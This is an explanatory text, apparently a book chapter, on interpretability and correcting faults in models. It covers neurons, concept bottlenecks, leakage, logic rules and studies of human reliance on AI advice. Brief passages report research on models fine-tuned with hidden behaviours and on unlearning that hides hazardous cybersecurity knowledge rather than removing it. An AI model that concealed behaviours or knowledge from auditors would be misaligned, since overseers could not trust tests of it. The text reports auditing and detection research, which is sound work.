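Karvonen and Marks didn't need to know what any single neuron does. A neuron in a language model adds a varying multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. For years most researchers thought individual neurons were too confusing to study, because one neuron often responds to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into features that are easier to interpret.

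Evidence from 2026 suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as these learned features, so tracing a computation through neurons needn't involve more parts. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers had misread the early examples and that people can now understand most neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately, but calls the overall view a working hypothesis.

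In a follow-up from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of a model that handled each token (a word or piece of a word). The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone who traces a decision through a large model therefore has more neurons to examine, even if each one is clear.

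At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, a pairing that makes sense once someone looks at the output. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

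These findings make a fault easier to locate but not necessarily easier to correct. A fact that depends on many readable neurons is like a mistake spread over hundreds of leaves in a decision tree, and each neuron is also used in other cases. Changing a few neurons may be enough to correct some faults. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons can be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and that they help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

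Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand whole networks, but now gives more attention to work with nearer-term uses, including finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours. This work is closer to what someone with a faulty decision model needs.

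Shone and Dunlap's second post also examines models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A lender could likewise mistake a hidden fault for a corrected one if it tested the correction only with the prompts it had used to develop it. The fault might then return when an applicant's letter used different words.

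Nobody can read an opaque model in full, so checking a correction for side effects means running cases through the model before and after the change. If 300 randomly chosen applications outside the affected group all get the same decision as before, the true share of changed decisions could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. For a lender with 10,000 such applicants, that is 100 people. If 3,000 applications show no changes, the limit falls to 0.1%, or 10 people. A test of this size is practical because the lender only needs to know whether each decision changed, not whether it was right.

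## Adding correctable concepts and rules to a neural network

Developers can make a neural network easier to correct by planning for corrections before they train it. This matters most for images, sound and free text, where no readable model works well on the raw inputs. For example, the network for detecting pneumonia had learned to use the word "portable" on chest X-rays. Its developers could mark the word as irrelevant and penalise the network for relying on it. They could make the network report medical findings, such as fluid in the lungs, and base the diagnosis on those alone. Or they could feed the findings into rules written by doctors. All three designs leave part of the network opaque, and each lets people correct different faults.

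### Marking what should not matter

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark the parts of each training image that shouldn't affect the answer. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, where ŷ_nk is the predicted probability that image n belongs to class k, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term penalises the network for making predictions for the wrong reasons. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked pixel d of image n, and the derivative measures how much a slight change to that pixel would alter the predictions. The third is a standard term that keeps the network's weights, θ, small.

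Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

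Held-out data that contains the same squares can't help choose λ₁, because a network that uses the squares will score best on that data. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms roughly equal in size. When nobody knows what to mark, they suggest training one model, marking whatever it was most sensitive to, and training another, so that an expert can choose between them. On the digits, the second model already recovered full accuracy.

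Later results are less encouraging. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. They measured accuracy on images where the shortcut was random. Methods that penalised attention outside the clothing moved up to 14 percentage points more of the explanation onto the clothing, on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra images that showed only the clothing raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. It worked best for squares and backgrounds, because cutting out the clothing doesn't remove a tint. These gains are probably best cases, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same kind of test.

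An explanation can improve more than the model does, partly because a derivative describes only small changes. Suppose a network gives one answer for any dark square and another for any light one. Making a square slightly lighter hardly changes the network's predictions, so the penalty is close to zero, but replacing a dark square with a light one still changes the answer.

The same doubt applies to medical images. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. They penalised four networks when their heat maps highlighted areas outside the right box. The share of the heat map inside the boxes rose by 34 to 50 percentage points. Mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks X-rays with an abnormality above those without it, changed by between −0.004 and +0.069. They trained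 each network once, so the smaller changes could be chance. They also used the same type of heat map for training and evaluation, and they caution that better alignment is not direct evidence of what causes the predictions. A more direct test would add the word "portable" to some X-rays, erase it from others, and count how many predictions change.

### Deciding from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. One computes concepts from the input, c = g(x), and the other computes the decision from those concepts alone, y = f(c). In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to turn an ordinary network into one. The developer gives one layer as many neurons as there are concepts, and trains each neuron to match a concept that people have labelled in the training images.

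For example, suppose a hospital's model for knee X-rays uses two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and computes the log-odds of severe arthritis as

$$-3 + 2 \times \text{narrow joint space} + 3 \times \text{bone spur}$$

1. The network gives an X-ray 0.8 for a narrow joint space and 0.9 for a bone spur.
2. The log-odds are −3 + 1.6 + 2.7 = 1.3, which is a risk of 79%. The hospital refers patients to a surgeon above 50%, so it would refer this one.
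3. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0.
4. The log-odds fall to −1.4, which is a risk of 20%, and the hospital doesn't refer the patient.

Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on a dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts. Without corrections, their best concept bottleneck models predicted severity on a scale from 0 to 3 with a typical error of 0.42, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.44. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best one did slightly worse than an ordinary network, with 19.9% errors compared with 17.5%. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A program, not a radiologist, made the corrections by copying the right values from the dataset's labels, so the result shows what perfect corrections could achieve.

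Recent tests of this kind also report large gains. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), automatic corrections raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, from 81.7% to 87.1%. They fixed 41% of the errors and made 2.7% of the right answers wrong. On bird photographs, they fixed 61% of the errors and made 9.9% of the right answers wrong, or about one new error for every two fixed. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a model that classifies an image from a written caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes the model most often got wrong. However, the concept came from the correct class, so it also hinted at the answer.

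Real users get much less benefit. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin lesions each with a concept bottleneck model. Seven participants made 93 changes to concepts, but only 14 of these altered the model's diagnosis. The changes usually made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. The researchers think the model gave the concepts different weights than the doctors did. Participants who changed concepts got 78.6% of their own diagnoses right, compared with 78.0% for the others, though 12 people are too few to reveal a modest difference.

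Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran much larger studies, with 705 people. One group of participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. The models were right about 80% of the cases. Participants' accuracy depended on the help they received:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
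|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance. With the sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. With the emails there was no such difference, perhaps because anyone can see whether a bird has a striped chest, while people may disagree about whether an email creates "time pressure". About 35% of the people who could change concepts never did. When these people were excluded, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly better than with the model's answer alone. However, people who check concepts may also be more careful in general.

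The participants changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. At these rates, if a model gets 90 of every 100 concepts right, people would make about 3 corrections and 4 or 5 new errors for sparrows, and about 2 corrections and 8 new errors for emails. Participants probably made some of the changes to see how the model would react. Still, inviting people to change any concept may do as much harm as good. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that the value of corrections depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to check. A hospital could ask radiologists to check only concepts that the network often gets wrong and that could change the decision.

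### Leakage

A correction can also fail because of leakage, which means that a concept's score carries information about something other than the concept. This can happen when the developer trains both parts of the model together, by minimising

$$\text{error in the decision} + \lambda \times \text{error in the concepts}$$

With a small λ, the training algorithm gains more by making the scores useful for the decision than by making them match the concepts.

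Suppose that patients who can't walk have their knees X-rayed with a portable machine, and that they are more likely to have severe arthritis. The model has one concept, and its log-odds are −5 + 8 × bone spur. Training could produce these scores:

| X-ray | Score for bone spur | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spur, portable machine | 0.9 | 90% |
| Spur, fixed machine | 0.6 | 45% |
| No spur, portable machine | 0.4 | 14% |
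| No spur, fixed machine | 0.1 | 1.5% |

If a score above 0.5 counts as a spur, the network is right every time, so measuring its concept accuracy reveals no problem. But when a radiologist confirms the spur in the second row by setting its score to 1, the risk jumps from 45% to 95%, even though the radiologist and the network agreed. The jump would be appropriate if the score of 0.6 reflected real doubt about the spur. Here, however, the score depends on the machine even when the spurs are equally clear, which is the sign of leakage.

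When Koh and colleagues trained a knee model with λ = 0.01, replacing its concepts with the true values slightly increased the error. Leakage would explain this result, but they didn't look for the hidden information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also acknowledges that results depend strongly on the weight λ.

The simplest precaution is to train the two parts separately, with f learning from the labelled concepts instead of the network's scores. Koh and colleagues found that this version was the most accurate once all ten concepts had been corrected, but slightly less accurate without corrections, with an error of 0.435 compared with 0.418. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f also helps, because both knees with spurs would then get the same risk. Some developers add a direct path from the image to the decision to make up for missing concepts. This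 makes corrections less reliable, because the path may carry information about the spur that remains after the radiologist has changed the score.

### Rules in the model and rules in the training

In a model with a logic layer, a network recognises the concepts and explicit rules turn them into a decision. For example, a driving system might have the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". The network estimates from a camera image that the probability of a red light is 0.2 and the probability of a pedestrian is 0.7. If the two are independent, the logic layer calculates a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76 that there is a reason to stop. Anyone can see that this result comes mainly from the pedestrian estimate. If the law changes, an engineer can edit the rule, and every later decision will follow the new version.

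Experts can write such rules, and inductive logic programming and some neural networks can learn them. Perreault and colleagues built networks whose weights run from −1 to 1. A weight of 1 means a condition must hold, −1 means it must not hold, and 0 means it doesn't matter. One of these networks, trained only on finished games of noughts and crosses and whether X had won, learned the exact rules for winning.

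Developers can instead use a rule only as a penalty during training. The driving network would then output its own probability of stopping, s, as well as the probability p of a pedestrian. If these are treated as independent, it breaks the rule about pedestrians with probability p(1 − s), so the developers could add the penalty

$$-\ln\big(1 - p(1 - s)\big)$$

For p = 0.9 and s = 0.6, the penalty is 0.45, and it falls to zero as s approaches 1. But training balances this penalty against the other terms in the loss. After training, the rule exists only as a tendency spread over the network's weights, where nobody can read or edit it. The network can still assign a 90% probability to a pedestrian and drive on. Marra and colleagues stress this difference between encouraging a system to follow a rule and enforcing the rule when the system makes a decision. Even an enforced rule depends on the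 network's output, so it can't help if the network misses the pedestrian.

In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that a language model that takes actions needs several points where people can inspect and change its work, because a single layer of concepts can't show which step went wrong. In Yang's example, a customer-service system processes a refund in steps, and someone can correct the amount before the customer receives it. Yang offers this as a proposal, without experiments, and acknowledges that nobody has yet built a set of symbols broad enough for everything a language model deals with.

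### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can satisfy every rule even when its concepts don't have their intended meanings, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that is given three images of digits and only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labeling every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

Their driving example is closer to real use. Suppose the developers train the system only on whether it should stop, and never label the lights or the pedestrians:

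| Scene | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | yes | no | stop |
| Pedestrian | yes | no | stop |
| Clear road | no | no | go |

A driving network can make every decision correctly even if it classifies pedestrians as red lights, because a car must stop for both. The error becomes dangerous if an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. Even with a correct new rule, the ambulance drives at a pedestrian because the network classifies the pedestrian as a red light.

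Anyone who compares the concepts with the images can see this mistake, whereas leakage would be hard to notice in this system because the concepts would look right. Testing only the decisions would miss the mistake. Adding more rules can exclude some wrong meanings but may leave others. Labelling the concepts in some of the training images is more direct, especially in images where only one of the two concepts is present, such as a pedestrian crossing at a green light.

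### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues used this kind of design to find and correct a real fault in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They trained programs to play Atari video games, including Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Their system first lists the objects on the screen, then calculates relations between them, such as distances. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these relations, and an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree that people can read.

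The tree for Pong based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, and the correlation between that paddle's height and the ball's is above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the system played no better than random.

Ordinary neural networks trained on the screen images failed in the same way. Their heat maps had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested that the networks were playing for sensible reasons. The readable model therefore revealed a fault that the opaque networks shared and that the usual explanations had not shown.

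To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the system. The new version could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In other settings, removing an input often fails because the system uses correlated inputs instead, such as inhaler use in place of asthma. Pong has so few objects that, without the opponent's paddle, the system had to follow the ball.

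The conditions were favourable in other ways. The researchers chose the correction, so the study doesn't show whether other people would have found it. They also read the objects' positions from the game's memory instead of recognising the objects in the image. When they simulated recognition errors by hiding 5% of objects and shifting positions by a few pixels, a neural version of the system still learned to play eight of the nine games about as well, but recognition errors from a camera on a real road would be less regular than these.

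### The five tests

How many of the five tests for a targeted correction each design passes depends on where the fault is:

| Correction | Locate | Change in place | Reach every case | Spare the others | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise marked regions | Only if someone knows the shortcut | No | Not reliably | Not reliably | By testing |
| Change a concept in one case | If the user notices | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if there is no leakage |
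| Edit a simple f or a logic rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if concepts keep their meaning | Yes, on the same condition |
| Retrain g | By testing each concept | No | Not reliably | Not reliably | By testing each concept |

Penalising marked regions passes none of the tests reliably. It is still useful when people know the shortcut but can't name the concepts that should replace it. Even then, it is often better to use the same marks to remove or randomise the shortcut in the training images.

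The radiologist who set the spur's score to 0 corrected the decision for one patient, but the next X-ray with the same flaw will probably get the same wrong score. If the model gives spurs too much weight, changing the 3 in the formula to a 2 corrects this for every patient, just as editing an additive model does. This works only if f is simple enough to read. Koh and colleagues used a small neural network for f on the X-rays, so nobody could make such an edit. Retraining to correct the Pong system also changed more than one entry in a tree, so the researchers had to test the new system's play as a whole.

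Faults in g are as hard to correct as in any other opaque model, but the concepts make them easier to find. A radiologist can check right away whether an X-ray shows a bone spur, while a hospital may wait years to learn whether a patient's arthritis becomes severe. The hospital can therefore measure the error rate for each concept on each type of X-ray machine, and collect relabelled X-rays for the concept that needs retraining.

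## Testing whether people rely on a model when they should

Loan officers who can override a model, and doctors who can change its concepts, must notice the model's errors to protect people from them. An organisation can test whether its staff notice these errors with a fairly simple experiment, and researchers have run many such experiments.

### How to run the test

1. Collect cases with known right answers, including some where the model's advice is wrong.
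2. Have each person judge a case without the advice, and record the judgement.
3. Show the advice and record the final decision.
4. Assign people at random to different versions of the advice, such as with and without an explanation.
5. Score the cases with right advice and those with wrong advice separately.

Cases where the advice is wrong can be hard to find. If a borrower with a predicted risk of 45% repays the loan, the prediction wasn't necessarily wrong, because most such borrowers should repay. Planting a fault is easier. The bank could give officers the uncorrected loan model, with its bump in the fourth income band, and count how many override its refusal of the applicant with a missed payment.

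The test should also keep roughly the real proportion of wrong advice, because people soon stop following a model that is wrong half the time. This makes cases with wrong advice scarce. If 50 officers each see 20 cases, and the advice is wrong in four of those cases, the group has 200 chances to override wrong advice. A difference in override rates between two such groups could easily be due to chance if it is less than about 10 percentage points.

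The judgement in step 2 matters because an officer who would have refused the applicant anyway hasn't relied on the model. Suppose two groups of officers each judge 100 applications, and the advice is right for 80 of them. On their own, the officers are right about 56 of those 80 and about 14 of the other 20. That leaves 24 cases in which right advice could correct an officer and 14 in which wrong advice could mislead one. If officers who already agree with the advice never change their minds, the results might be:

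| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Officer was wrong and accepted right advice | 12 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Officer was right and overrode wrong advice | 12 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Correct decisions in all | 80 | 77 |

The explanation led officers to accept four more pieces of good advice but to give up seven correct judgements. It also raised trust, so a bank that measured only trust would have adopted it.

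When the judgement is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's and u₂ is the person's final one. An officer who first estimates a risk of 30%, sees the model's 45% and settles on 36% has a weight of advice of 6/15, or 0.4. This measures how much the model influenced the officer, but whether 0.4 is too low or too high depends on whether the model was right or wrong.

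Asking people for a judgement before they see the model's advice can change how they use the advice. If staff will see the advice immediately in their daily work, the test needs a group that also sees it immediately.

### Readable models and unusual cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression with either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The researchers made the two-input and eight-input versions give the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

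In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing the model's predictions. They also said they were slightly more confident in their model than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. But they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though people in every group would have made better estimates there by following their model more.

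The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was clearly too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model estimated $1.48 million on average. The researchers had expected the opposite, but a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

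In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms, and that guessing the model's prediction had anchored them to a high price. In the fourth experiment, they stopped asking people to guess the model's prediction and warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who weren't warned again corrected the model less when they saw the weights, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

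This is strong evidence that showing people a model's workings doesn't by itself help them catch its errors. It is weaker evidence that readable models are harmful, because the effect depended on the order of the steps and a short warning removed it. The participants were also members of the public who used the model for a few minutes. An analyst might spend a day reading an additive model's curves, but an officer handling an application only glances at them. For the officer, a note that the model learned from only 50 applicants in the applicant's income band might be more useful than the whole curve.

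A newer experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained an EBM on too little data, so that its predictions of bike rentals had obvious faults, such as higher demand in strong wind. They told 42 people with professional experience that the model was imperfect and gave them 16 practice cases with feedback, including eight on which the model did badly. On new cases, the participants' average error was 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model. When asked which part of a curve was wrong, they chose correctly from six options about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

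All the participants saw the curves, so the experiment doesn't show that the curves caused the improvement. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a fixed page of answers. The practice cases may have caused the improvement, because participants saw the model fail and found out the right answer. The people who judged New York apartments had practised too, but on typical apartments. A bank that trains its officers to use a model should therefore include cases that the model gets badly wrong.

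### Explanations and wrong advice

In a randomised trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using written case descriptions and chest X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that half saw only the model's prediction, while the other half also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the prediction was based on. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication, each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one.

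Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The models changed this by:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not significantly change the harm from the biased model, even though they highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Post-hoc explanations can misdescribe a model, but these gave the clinicians a useful clue, which they mostly missed. The trial used written cases, and doctors with a patient in front of them might notice more. It also tested heat maps, which show which parts of an image a model used but not what it inferred from them.

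Other medical results are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The last gain wasn't significant, even though the surgeons always saw the heat maps last, when they had the most practice. But *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that factory workers and radiologists did better with heat maps than with the AI's answers alone. Heat maps may help most when the difficulty is finding a small defect in a large image, because a person can check the highlighted spot immediately.

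Gains in appropriate reliance can look different when right and wrong advice are scored separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI system that combined several kinds of input. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. But explanations changed how often people followed the advice no differently when it was right than when it was wrong, so there was no sign that they helped people tell the two apart. If advice is usually right, people can improve their score by following it more often. Splitting up the advice measurably reduced how often people correctly overrode it.

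*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two kinds of remedy for over-reliance: helping people understand the AI system and making them consider the evidence themselves. The apartment experiments favour the second kind. Asking people to make a judgement first and pointing out an unusual case both directed their attention to the apartment, while showing them the weights directed it to the model. Judging first takes staff time, so an organisation may want to require it only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

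### What the averages show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages:

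| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice usually helped people, but on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. In one study in the collection, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with help from an AI system that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was also right 73% of the time, people scored 55% alone and 69% with its help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

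Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results. The average for the combinations may be slightly too low, because chance tends to inflate the better of two noisy scores. The experiments also varied widely and predate current language models, which outperform people on more tasks. If the pattern still holds, people who review these models' answers will more often make the results worse.

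In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) analyzed 27 articles about choices between fixed options. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help. But in a comparison of 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the advice improved performance only a little, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed the important inputs, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the result. A 2022 meta-analysis had found a positive effect overall, but it covered only nine articles.

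These averages don't rule out large benefits in particular settings, but they do mean that a vendor who says an explanation will help staff catch errors should have to show it on the task in question. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the bank should compare officers who have the model with officers who don't. If the bank may automate some decisions, it should also compare the officers with the model alone, and perhaps give officers only the kinds of application where they improve the result. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could be chance.

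### Letting people adjust the output

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject a model that would help them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than they do. In 2018 they reported a partial remedy, which was to let people adjust the model's predictions. They asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised test and let them choose beforehand whether to use an imperfect model. About a third chose it when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust them a little. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference.

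Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with bike rentals and 280 people, and showed half of them the curves of an additive model. Participants knew that the model's average error was about 80 bikes. Of those who had to use its predictions unchanged or not at all, 51.1% chose the model. Of those who could change each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% did. Showing the curves had no significant effect, as 63.9% of people who saw them chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't. The researchers calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw, so the curves may still help slightly.

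Being able to adjust the predictions also made people more accurate. The average error was 128 bikes in the group with fixed predictions, 110 in the group with limited adjustments and 100 in a third group that always saw the predictions and could change them freely. Most of this improvement probably came from using the model at all. If its error was also about 80 on the test cases, the people who rejected the fixed version must have had an average error of about 179, because 0.511 × 80 + 0.489 × 179 is 128. On average, all three groups would have done better to accept every prediction unchanged. However, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

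These experiments show that control makes people more willing to use a model, but people who are willing to use a model may not be able to correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite research in which people became more willing to use a system they could modify even though the modifications had no effect. Bohlen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which, according to its title, a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but decreased their accuracy.

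The limit on adjustments also determines which errors people can correct. Suppose officers may change a predicted risk by up to 3 percentage points, and the bank refuses anyone above 40%. An officer who recognises the fault in the fourth income band can lower the applicant's risk only from 45% to 42%, so the bank still refuses the loan. A wider limit would let the officer approve it, but would also let a prejudiced officer refuse someone else. Allowing small adjustments is a reasonable way to get staff to use a good model, but officers also need a way to report a fault so that someone can correct it for every applicant.

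### Editing the model and understanding it

Changing a model's rules gives people more control than adjusting its output, and it may also teach them how the model works. The study of GAM Changer, the program for editing additive models, didn't measure whether people learned this, but *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did, using a system called CoExplain and 43 students from one university. The students' three tasks were to predict whether someone has a high income, whether a house is expensive and whether a patient has heart disease.

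CoExplain trains a small neural network and then a decision tree that imitates it, so that users can read the tree. In the study, the two agreed on about 97% of cases. When a user writes or edits rules, the system converts them into an equivalent network. The user can then ask for improvements, and CoExplain trains this network further by minimising

$$L_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b L_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_t L_{\text{topology}}$$

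The first term measures errors on the data. The second penalizes changes to the predictions of the user's rules, and the third penalizes changes to the structure of the tree. The user sets the strength of both penalties with sliders, then accepts or rejects the suggested changes.

Fifteen students could only read the tree, 14 edited it by hand, and 14 edited it with CoExplain's suggestions. For each of 20 cases per task, they predicted the model's answer without looking at the tree, predicted it again while looking at the tree, and then saw the model's answer and the correct one. Students in the two editing groups could revise their rules as they went.

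| | Reading only | Manual editing | Assisted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the model's answer: income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Predicted the model's answer: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Predicted the model's answer: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
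| Editing time per task | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The predictions in the table were made with the tree in view. Editors also did better without it, by 14 or 15 percentage points on the income task.

The two accuracy rows reflect a mismatch that Chen and colleagues created on purpose. They divided each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the original model on one part, and gave every student a guideline rule drawn from the other. Because editors started from this rule, manual editing made the model 19 points less accurate on the original data and 22 points more accurate on the data behind the guideline. Which model is better depends on the population it will serve. A hospital, for example, would want the edited model if its patients resembled the guideline data more than the original data. CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of the accuracy lost on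 the original data.

The editors' higher scores for predicting the model are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Editors predicted the results of rules they had written themselves, while readers had learned one rule and had to predict a model that followed another. Researchers could separate the benefit of editing from that of familiarity by asking editors to predict a model someone else had edited. The 14 manual editors also appear to be the students from an earlier design study, so assignment to groups may not have been fully random.

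Predicting a model's answer also does not show that a person can tell when it is wrong. Someone who writes a false rule into a model will predict its answers well and agree with its mistakes. In the design study, most students preferred rules that matched their own reasoning, even when the guideline rule was more accurate. Students who edited with assistance accepted about 90% of the suggested changes, which may mean that the suggestions were good or that the students relied on them too much. After CoExplain kept rejecting age as a factor in house prices, one student decided that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see".

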